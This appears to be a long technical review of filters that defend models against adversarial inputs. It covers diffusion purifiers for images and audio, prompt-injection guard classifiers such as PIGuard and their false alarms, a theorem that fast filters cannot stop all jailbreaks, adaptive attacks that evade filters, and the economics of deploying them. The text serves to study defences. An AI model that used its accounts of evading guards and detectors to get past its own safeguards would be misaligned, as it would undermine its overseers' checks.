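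The purifier EditorClean worked for several purposes. In one test, a generator learned an artist's style from a few pictures, and another model checked whether its output matched that style. The match rate was 99.7% when the generator learned from unprotected pictures and 9.0% when it learned from pictures protected by a method called AdvDM. Applying JPEG compression to the protected pictures raised the rate to 66.0%, and applying EditorClean raised it to 99.7%.

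For image editing, Zhao and colleagues compared edits of purified photographs with edits of the clean originals, using PSNR, where higher means more similar. On photographs protected with AdvPaint, the purifier EditorClean raised the score from 13.83 to 19.35 dB. That is close to its limit, since photographs that had never been perturbed scored only 19.58 dB after passing through it. JPEG changed unprotected photographs less and scored 22.23 dB. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget, JPEG beat EditorClean against one of the six protection methods, DiffusionGuard, by 20.31 to 19.43 dB, probably because EditorClean's own changes to the photographs then affected the edits more than the perturbation did.

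On 1,024 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, attacked by AutoAttack at 4/255, the results were:

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| EditorClean | 69.0% | 65.6% |

EditorClean itself lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on clean images, and the attack lowered it by only 3.4 more. Under attack, EditorClean was more accurate than DiffPure, but the difference could be due to chance, and Nie and colleagues had originally reported slightly higher accuracy for DiffPure in the same kind of test.

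Zhao and colleagues did not optimise the attack through either purifier. DiffPure did much worse on ImageNet once the attack took it into account, and we can't tell from EditorClean's 65.6% whether it would fall as far. The two uses of the purifier also differ in who acts last. Someone protecting a photograph must choose the perturbation before publishing the photograph, and whoever downloads it can then pick any purifier. When the purifier protects a classifier, the operator installs it first, and the attacker can study it for as long as necessary before attacking.

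EditorClean also takes about a minute per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090. That is tolerable for someone cleaning a few photographs to edit, but too slow for an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds.

### Images unlike the training data

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image, then replaces what the noise has hidden with whatever was likely in its training images. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about DiffPure's level for ImageNet, to the scan with the small spot, the spot becomes hard to distinguish from noise. The spot has an L2 length of 0.5, so the noisy scan is typically only e^(0.5² / (2 × 0.25²)), or about 7, times as likely with the spot as without it.

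If half of the training images had such a spot, a perfect denoiser would put the probability that it is real at 88%. If one in a thousand did, the probability would be less than 1%, and the denoiser would almost always fill in healthy tissue. Both probabilities are correct for their training data, but replacing a real lesion with healthy tissue could be disastrous for the patient. A purifier trained on everyday photographs has no useful estimate of how common lesions are.

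DiffPure made LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, worse at answering questions about photographs of text. Fu and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on TextVQA fell from 37.1% to 20.9%, a result that *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* cites. The drop could come from the unfamiliar content, the loss of resolution or both.

The newer TextVQA results help separate these causes. All the purifiers in that study used the same diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, which contains few close-ups of text. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered scores on tiles by less than 3 points, so unfamiliar images did little harm when the purifier added little noise. DC-4, which adds more noise and so leaves more for the diffusion model to fill in, lowered scores by 10.8 points per draw.

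The shop pages were an easier case because their product photographs came from ImageNet, and the purifier had been trained on the same kind of picture. A shop whose products differ only in the small print on the box would be closer to TextVQA, where DC-4 lowered the second model's score by about 26.5 points.

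## Filters for text and sound

A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so an attacker can shift each number slightly and a filter can try to undo the shift. Text has no numbers to shift in this way, so much of the reasoning behind image filters doesn't apply to text.

### Comparing two transcripts

An attack on speech recognition often aims for a sentence of the attacker's choosing. A listener hears "this is no place for you" and the system transcribes "hey google". Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used a filter to detect such clips instead of repairing them:

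1. Transcribe the clip x as it arrives.
2. Transform the waveform with a filter g and transcribe g(x).
3. Count the single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other and divide by the length of the longer one. If this character error rate is above a threshold, reject the clip.

The idea is that a small disturbance ruins a finely tuned perturbation but leaves ordinary speech intelligible. Three of the five transforms were crude: storing each sample with fewer bits, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, and damping very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the loudness of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly the way people hear pitch, and then estimates a waveform that fits them. Linear predictive coding (LPC) fits a simple model of the vocal tract to each 25-millisecond window, then passes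 new random noise through the model to recreate the sound.

Every transform distinguished attacked clips from clean ones with at least 95% accuracy when the attack aimed to produce a particular phrase, and with 83% to 92% accuracy when it only garbled the transcript. The test used 100 clips, and the attacks did not take the filter into account.

Hussain and colleagues then attacked the recogniser and the filter together, so that both transcripts would match the target phrase. Fooling an undefended system required a change of only 81 in sample values, which range from −32,768 to 32,767.

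| Transform | Largest change allowed | Largest change used, on average | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer bits | 500 | 215 | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 50% |
| Damped frequencies | 500 | 92 | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 95.5% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 50% |
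| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The filter that stores fewer bits did worse than guessing on one measure. An attacked clip had a higher character error rate than a clean one only 11% of the time, so the attacked clips looked more trustworthy than the clean ones.

Attacks that beat Mel inversion or LPC needed noise that people could easily hear. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack than images because the attack must produce the target words at every moment, both before and after the transform. That is plausible, but they ran the adaptive attack on only one recogniser, and gradients through an estimated waveform may be poor. Audible noise also wouldn't prevent an attack on a voice assistant when nobody is in the room to hear it.

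The WaveGuard paper describes its detector as ready to use with any speech recogniser. The detector is easy to attach, but its threshold depends on how well the recogniser copes with rebuilt speech, and 100 clips are too few to set that threshold for a product. Even with no false alarms in 100 clips, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%. A detector also can't restore the original command, so an attacker who only wants to block the command succeeds.

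### Purifying a waveform

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the DiffPure recipe to sound. Its purifier, AudioPure, uses a diffusion model trained on raw waveforms to add 3 of the model's 200 steps of noise and then remove the noise. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested it on recognising spoken digits. The middle columns show accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack through the filter, and the last column shows accuracy under an attack that only queries the system.

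| Defence | Clean | L-infinity 0.002 | L2 0.253 | Query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Five simple filters | 99–100% | 1% | 0% | 16–24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion on spectrograms | 99% | 71% | 49% | not given |

The last row shows the most direct test of applying an image filter to sound. A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so Wu and colleagues could train an image-style diffusion model on spectrograms. This model protected the classifier much less than AudioPure did, with a gap of 35 points under the L2 attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a spectrogram lacks some of the information in the waveform.

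AudioPure worked fairly well across classifiers. Robust accuracy was 79% to 85% for four networks that take spectrograms as input and 70% for one that takes the waveform directly.

AudioPure's robustness figures may be too high because Wu and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which had greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. Averaging over more random draws barely changed AudioPure's results, but this doesn't correct a biased gradient. With only three denoising steps, ordinary backpropagation would probably fit in memory, so a re-test should be easy.

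The noise alone masks very little of the perturbation. With the usual constants for this diffusion model, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, while the perturbation can have an L2 length of 0.253, about ten times as large. The ratio is almost the same for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. With much heavier noise, Wu and colleagues certified 40% of clips at a radius of 0.25, but the system recognised only about 45% of clean clips.

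Newer work hasn't settled the matter. The 2026 purifier for detecting fake speech, for example, was tested against BPDA and EOT but not against full-gradient attacks. It is also easy for a filter to preserve what a model needs to recognise ten digits. A model that answers questions about a recording may need the background sounds or the speaker's tone, and training a purifier on spoken digits doesn't reward it for keeping these.

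### What the image argument loses with text

The argument for purifying images depends on two assumptions, that a clean original lies close to the attacked input and that both have the same correct answer. Either assumption can fail for text.

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so nobody can change a token by 4/255 the way they can change a pixel. A measure of distance between texts has to count something like edits. Readers can usually see an edit, and a single one can reverse the meaning, as when deleting one word turns "Do not pay this invoice" into "Do pay this invoice."

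Often there is no clean original for a filter to restore. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. If someone simply asks for something harmful, the original request is itself harmful, so restoring it would not help. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model is only supposed to read, such as an email. The clean original is then the email without the instruction, but the added sentence may be natural English, so a model of natural text gives no basis for removing it.

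### Filters that rewrite the prompt

A filter can rewrite a prompt by having a second language model paraphrase it. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning but not the exact wording, this can remove a meaningless string of characters that an attacker found by automated search. An accurate paraphrase of a harmful request, however, is still harmful. Paraphrasing also worsens results on harmless prompts where exact wording matters, as in code, quotations or legal text, and the paraphrasing model may follow an injected instruction.

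Another defense changes characters at random in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. This resembles randomized smoothing, but the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the filter has probability q of replacing each character with a random one, and the attacker has changed k characters. The filter hides the attack completely only when it replaces all k of them, which has probability q^k. The total variation distance between copies of the clean and attacked prompts can therefore be as large as 1 − q^k. If q is 10%, this is 0.9 for a single changed character. To reduce it to 0.1, the filter would have to replace 90% of the text.

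So any protection depends on the attack being fragile. If a 100-character string stops working once at least five characters change, replacing 10% of characters at random breaks it in about 98% of copies, so the vote will almost always be correct. A request in plain words is less fragile, because a capable model can understand it despite the typos. How well the filter works therefore also depends on the attack and the model.

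### Filters that judge the prompt

A perplexity check measures how surprising a language model finds a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that score above a threshold. This catches gibberish but misses fluent harmful requests, which score low, and it may reject a harmless list of part numbers.

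A guard classifier learns from labelled examples instead. *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post from Mozilla.ai, describes some guards as small text classifiers and others as generative models prompted to judge. A guard is even easier to attach than an image filter. For example, *PIGuard*, a small classifier, takes only the prompt's text as input, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page. Accepted prompts reach the base model unchanged, so a guard avoids the errors that blurring or purifying an image causes, and it affects clean prompts only when it rejects them by mistake.

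But the right verdict depends on the model behind the guard, whereas the right label for a photograph of a panda is the same for every classifier. "Forward the attached contract to this address" is harmless if the model can only write replies, but it may be theft if the model can send email. A guard that receives only the text has to give the same verdict in both cases. The verdict also depends on what the model can interpret. An instruction that the model can't follow does no harm, and if the model can interpret an input that the guard can't, the guard has no reliable basis for a verdict. Upgrading the base model can therefore make an unchanged guard less accurate.

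### PIGuard and the word "ignore"

PIGuard, from a group led by Washington University in St. Louis, was first called InjecGuard. In the preprint that introduced it, *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that guards often reacted to single words. ProtectAI v2, an open guard, labelled the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" an attack and put most of its attention on "ignore".

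To measure this, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in attacks. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and note which ones it labels as attacks. No single token is an attack, so these are its biases.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts that use those tokens.
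4. Add these texts to the training data and train again from scratch.

The table converts their accuracy figures into false alarms.

| Guard | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other harmless text | Attacks detected | Time per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard, from Meta | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
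| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o in about 1/500 of the time. The preprint's claim that it beat the best existing model by 30.8% refers to a relative gain and compares it only with open guards. Its average score was 19.7 points higher than ProtectAI v2's and 6.3 points higher than Lakera Guard's. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, gives the relative gain as 30.4%.

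The NotInject result may also somewhat overstate PIGuard's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the extra training texts from the same instructions, so they probably resemble each other in style. However, the retraining also reduced false alarms on other harmless text from 18.6% to 14.3%, so PIGuard hadn't just learned that style.

A false-alarm rate of 14.3% is still high. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were attacks, PIGuard would catch about 77 of them and flag roughly 14,200 harmless inputs. The harmless texts in these benchmarks may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic, which would mean fewer false alarms in practice.

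### Guards in other groups' tests

Mozilla.ai ran an independent test of open-source guards. Miller says in a university news item, *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, that PIGuard took the "top spot". In its own post, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai found PIGuard effective at detecting injections in the email and table portions of BIPIA, a benchmark that Li and Liu had also used, but found critical gaps in protecting function calls, the commands through which an agent acts.

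*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two other guards on data unlike their training data. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs, but it caught just 8% of injections hidden in other material and none of the plainly harmful requests. A guard from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Li and Liu had measured a 48.6% detection rate for ProtectAI v2, so a guard's score on one collection of attacks is a poor guide to its score on another.

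The same paper used a Llama model as a judge and varied only the wording of its instructions. Detection of hidden injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that reached 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. The paper proposes a rival detector, which creates some conflict of interest, but the range is too wide to dismiss.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which also introduces a rival guard, repeated the NotInject test with newer models. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 0% and 3.5%. Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 prompts, as Li and Liu had also found. That low rate means little by itself, because Llama Guard 3 also missed 72% of the attacks in Li and Liu's test.

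Further training can bring the problem back in another form. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on injections hidden in several kinds of text. As the filter got better at finding injections in Wikipedia articles, its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. PIGuard showed the same effect after the same training, so the method that reduced its bias towards single words didn't prevent a bias towards a whole source. Before this training, Prompt Guard 2 separated attacks from harmless text better than PIGuard did, which suggests that PIGuard's lead elsewhere depends on the data.

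Training the base model to resist injections doesn't avoid the problem either. Li (2026) reports in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that inserting one suspicious token can raise false refusals by up to 50%.

### A theorem against prompt filters

Better training data might fix many of these errors. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether every filter weaker than the model it protects would still make some errors.

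Their main theorem starts from a source of innocent prompts, G, which must be varied enough that no one can list its prompts. For every such G, they prove that there is a language model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′, about as fast to run as G, such that:

- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

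A filter could still block the attacks by rejecting everything, but then it would reject the innocent prompts as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and running many computers in parallel doesn't help. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996, and their security depends on unproven but widely used assumptions about which calculations are slow.

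The theorem requires the filter to have less computing power than the model, because a filter with as much time as the model could solve whatever the model can. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, since an operator could use it in place of the model, unless it too still had to be made trustworthy. The claim that it could replace the model is less convincing than it sounds, because a judge as large as the model can still be useful if it was trained differently or has no power to act. But most guards do meet the theorem's condition. By Li and Liu's figures, one run of PIGuard takes about 60 billion operations, compared with nearly 1,400 billion for a small Llama 2 model.

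Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes essentially any practical one. They rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions (one-way functions for one, public-key encryption for the other), but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through a shared secret or a published key.

A separate result about filters that rewrite prompts draws on watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in a model's output. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then some model has adversarial prompts that survive a filter limited to those edits. The result depends on such a watermark existing, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that fully provable watermarks don't yet exist. It also doesn't rule out a filter that makes edits no watermark can survive, though such a filter may change what the user asked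 for.

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues is consistent with the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for any classifier, because that guarantee is only that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Ball and colleagues let the attacker write any prompt, and the filter has to recognise harm.

Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". Their theorem refutes the claim that one fast filter can protect *any* language model, because a single counterexample is enough, however artificial. It is much weaker evidence about the models people actually use, since M′ was built to behave badly on these prompts, and Ball and colleagues themselves call its behaviour contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that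 cost over 60 million dollars. That is a reason to look for such weaknesses in ordinary models, but not evidence that they exist.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much partial protection a filter can give. It proves that some attacks on some model get through, but not that such attacks are common or that a filter can't stop most others. Ball and colleagues note that new jailbreaks constantly challenge current filters, but how much a given filter reduces harm for a given model still has to be measured by experiment.

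## When adding a filter is worth its cost

A filter alters every input but helps only with adversarial ones. Whether an operator should install one therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do, as well as on the filter's test results.

### The break-even attack rate

Suppose a filter has a clean cost of 3 points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by 45 points (both numbers are assumed). If attackers have altered a share p of the inputs, then for every 100 inputs the filter causes 3(1 − p) new errors and prevents 45p. If all errors are equally harmful, it pays when

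45p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/48 = 6.25%.

If an error under attack is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold is

p > 3/(3 + 45k).

The table also gives the threshold for smaller gains in accuracy.

| k | Gain of 45 points | Gain of 15 points | Gain of 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.25% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.66% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.067% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.0067% | 0.020% | 0.060% |

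Suppose a photo app labels a million pictures a day, and an attacker has altered 100 of them. The filter would cause about 30,000 new errors a day and prevent 45. It would be worth installing only if each error it prevented did about 667 times as much harm as each one it caused, which is hard to imagine when the errors are mislabelled holiday pictures.

At a gate with face recognition, an ordinary error sends an employee to the guard's desk, while a successful attack lets in an intruder. If the operator considers admitting an intruder 1,000 times as harmful as sending an employee to the desk, the filter is worth adding when more than about one in 15,000 entries is an attack. At 1,000 entries a day, that is one attack every 15 days.

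This assumes that all the filter's new errors on clean inputs are refusals, which do little harm. If one in a hundred of these errors admits a stranger instead, the average new error is about 11 times as harmful, and the threshold rises to one attack in about 1,400 entries. So a gate's operator needs to know which kinds of errors the filter causes, which a single figure for clean accuracy doesn't show.

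The filter's computation and delay raise the threshold further. If running it on 100 inputs is as bad as making r ordinary errors, the threshold becomes (3 + r)/(3 + 45k). With r = 1 and k = 1, the threshold is 8.3%.

A filter that is better than no filter may still be worse than a milder one. Suppose a milder filter loses 1 point on clean inputs and gains 20 on adversarial ones. With k = 1, it is worth adding when the attack rate is above 4.8%, and the stronger filter is better than the milder one only above 7.4%. At an attack rate of 6.5%, both are better than nothing, but the milder filter is the better choice.

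### The gain depends on the attackers

The assumed gain of 45 points depends on both the filter and the attack. DC-4, the short diffusion purifier for shopping agents, lost 30 points of accuracy once the attacker took it into account. A loss that large would cut the assumed gain to 15 points and raise the threshold for equally harmful errors from 6.25% to 16.7%. The gate would still benefit, at one attack in about 5,000 entries. But if the gain is zero or negative, the filter isn't worthwhile at any attack rate. Lee and Kim found such a case, in which a purifier lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

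An operator also rarely knows p, and installing the filter may change it. Some attackers will give up, and those who remain are more likely to adapt. A gain measured with old attacks is therefore likely to shrink after the filter is deployed.

Real attackers may not use computed perturbations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends images it classifies with low confidence to human analysts. Researchers found that 100 of 4,600 such images (2.2%) were adversarial. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

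At that rate, the assumed filter would break even with k = 3 if it gained 45 points. It would probably gain less, because a filter that removes faint noise is unlikely to restore a cropped logo. The 2.2% also covers only images the detector was unsure about, so the rate across all its traffic could be quite different.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, includes a case in which altered logos fooled the component of a detection system that looks for imitations of known brands. Other components still flagged the websites, so the useful protection came from having several different checks.

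### What NIST and MITRE recommend

NIST names three classes of defence against adversarial inputs that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a network. Ordinary input filtering is not among them, though a diffusion denoiser appears, only as part of randomized smoothing. NIST adds that all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

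It recommends comparing defences on several measures at once. A filter is a poor choice if another loses less accuracy on clean inputs and has higher robust accuracy. No mathematical rule determines which of the remaining filters is best for everyone, so an organisation has to decide which measures matter most to it. The break-even calculation is one way to make that decision explicit.

MITRE is more open to filters. In its entry "Predictive AI Input Restoration", revised on 31 July 2026, MITRE recommends processing inputs to remove, reduce or disrupt perturbations, using methods such as denoising, compression and random transformations. It also tells operators to test these methods against adversaries who account for them. The new wording is more modest than that of an earlier version, which described processing all inputs to "nullify or reverse" perturbations, according to a copy on PromptRiskDB,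 a third-party site.

A defence's inclusion in MITRE's catalogue doesn't prove that it works. The entry on hardening models, for example, still lists defensive distillation, although NIST notes that an attack by Carlini and Wagner was effective against it.

Neither body recommends a filter as the only defence. MITRE lists it alongside measures such as hardened models, independent sensors and per-user request limits. Request limits are particularly important for random filters because they restrict how often an attacker can resubmit an image. But MITRE warns that these limits may not help if the attack needs few requests or the attacker can practise on a copy of the model.

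The evidence on image filters comes from experiments and prototypes, and none of it documents a filter in regular use against adversarial perturbations. Salman and colleagues put denoisers in front of commercial recognition services, but as outside researchers. The "Real-World Application" chapter of Gupta's 2021 Memphis dissertation, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks*, covers a proof-of-concept prototype. This lack of documented use is only weak evidence that nobody uses such filters, because MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about their AI systems, and an operator who follows that advice may leave no public record.

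### Using the filter as an alarm

An operator can avoid blurring clean images by using the filter only to check them. The best-known method, feature squeezing, applies WaveGuard's comparison to images. It classifies each image before and after reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much.

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for gibbon, 0.08 for panda and 0.02 for everything else. After smoothing, these become 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The absolute differences add up to 1.40 out of a maximum of 2, so a threshold of 1 would flag the image.

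An unflagged image gets its original prediction, so the clean cost consists only of false alarms. Suppose the alarm flags 5% of clean inputs and 80% of attacked ones, all of which would otherwise have succeeded. If checking a flagged input costs h times as much as an ordinary error, the alarm pays when

p > 5h/(5h + 80(k − h)).

For k = 1 and h = 0.1, the alarm's threshold is 0.69%, about a ninth of the filter's 6.25%. An alarm might suit an app that can ask its user to confirm a label. At a gate with 1,000 entries a day, the guard would make about 50 needless checks daily. If nobody can check and a refusal is as harmful as an error, the alarm is never worth using when k = 1.

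An alarm also leaves the base model undefended against any attack it misses. To evade the alarm, an attacker needs a perturbation that produces the same wrong label with and without the filter. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but Hussain and colleagues found that simple audio filters gave little protection against such attacks.

Image detectors have a similar history. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even when the attacker was unaware of the specific defence. They concluded that properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

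### Dual filtering

Dasgupta and Gupta's scheme checks an input twice. Before classification, it runs the image through a sequence of filters and measures how much they change it. Unlike feature squeezing, this stage doesn't need the classifier's prediction. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, searches for short, fast filter sequences that detect many attacks. After classification, outlier detectors check whether the input resembles clean examples of the class the model chose.

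Single filters did fairly badly on handwritten digits, each detecting between 50% and 75% of 250 attacked images, depending on the filter and the attack. These figures are not enough to work out a break-even rate, because Dasgupta and Gupta give no false alarm rates here and a detector that flagged every image would score 100%.

The full scheme did much better, with reported accuracy of 94% to 99% on CIFAR-10 across four attacks. The reported figures for feature squeezing are 88% against FGSM and 77% against JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot. The table has gaps for several rival methods, which suggests that some results came from earlier papers with different test conditions. In a separate test on two ImageNet classes, gorillas and hyenas, the paper's own method had detection rates of 68% and 87% for FGSM, and 73% and 72% for PGD.

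The scheme switches between filter sequences and outlier detectors to resist adaptive attacks, and keeps retraining on the inputs it receives. Dasgupta and Gupta assume that attackers "cannot perceive our defenses", which is a strong assumption because an attacker can average over a set of possible filters without knowing which one the scheme will use next.

Retraining creates another risk. NIST describes industrial control systems whose operators retrain detectors on data from normal operation. An attacker can feed in misleading data during retraining so that the detector later fails to flag a real attack. A scheme that sorts incoming images into "clean" and "adversarial" and learns from the result could have the same weakness.

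### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect that something is wrong with an image than to label it correctly. If a detector is robust to perturbations of size ε, it can be used to build a classifier that is equally robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

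"Robust" here means that the detector accepts the clean image x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The new classifier receives an image x′, which lies within ε/2 of x, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of x′ for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

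The search must succeed in principle, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. A similar argument shows that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 would take far too much computation to run in practice, but Tramèr uses the resulting classifier to check whether detector claims are plausible. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, while the best known result without extra data was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known.

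Results for certified defences fit the theorem well. One certified detector had a provable error rate within 3% of the rate the theorem predicts from the best certified classifier.

The reduction doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false, because an efficient detector could exist even if the only corresponding classifier is inefficient. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use such extra computation to make a model more robust, and that the main limit seems to be the amount of training data. NIST's summary, that detection is "equivalent to robust classification", omits both the extra computation and the factor of two.

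The same check applies to dual filtering, which Dasgupta and Gupta tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. If their 98% detection rate for FGSM held against every perturbation within that budget, with almost no errors or false alarms on clean images, it would imply a classifier with about 98% accuracy at 4/255. Classifiers have improved since 2021, but the strongest unfiltered network in the comparison by Stalder and colleagues classified only 93.68% of images correctly even without an attack. The 98% rate is much more believable if it applies only to the particular attacks Dasgupta and Gupta ran.

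### Testing again after a change

With a plug-in filter, an operator can avoid retraining the base model but still has to test the combined system f(g(x)), which changes whenever the model, the filter or the incoming images change.

Replacing the base model can greatly change how much a filter reduces accuracy on clean inputs, as DC-4 showed with photographs of text and two closely related vision-language models. Robustness also needs to be retested, because perturbations computed for the old model may be unusually weak against the new one. An alarm based on changed predictions needs a new threshold as well.

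A new camera may alter the noise, sharpness or compression of every image. A purifier could then wrongly treat unfamiliar sensor noise as something to remove, and an alarm could start flagging ordinary pictures. Neither problem would necessarily cause a visible software fault.

Changing the resolution can invalidate a certificate. The traffic-sign system tested by Saxena and colleagues used 9-by-9-pixel masks to cover 5-by-5-pixel stickers. At twice the resolution, the same sticker is 10 by 10 pixels, so no single mask can cover it. Doubling an image's width and height also doubles the L2 length of an attack that changes every value by 4/255, so a noise level chosen for the smaller images may be too low.

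MITRE lists monitoring and maintenance among the stages at which input restoration applies, and in a separate entry it recommends validating models and watching for data drift. Neither entry specifies who should do this work. The filter's maker can't test every possible base model, and the base model's owner may not know a filter is there. The responsibility therefore falls most naturally on the operator, who has both the filter and the model and sees the real inputs.

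Measuring the filter's effect on clean images is an easy part of the work, and an operator can repeat the test after every update. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 labelled clean images with and without the filter, and the filter spoils 40 correct answers and fixes 10 wrong ones. Accuracy on clean images falls by 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Even if the gain is exactly 45 points and k = 1, the uncertainty in that 3-point loss alone means the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 8.9%.

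Adaptive tests take more skill, because someone has to design an attack on the new combination. NIST observes that such testing is often difficult and time-consuming, which leads to less rigorous evaluations. An operator who can't run such a test after each change should not keep using the old robustness figure in the break-even calculation.
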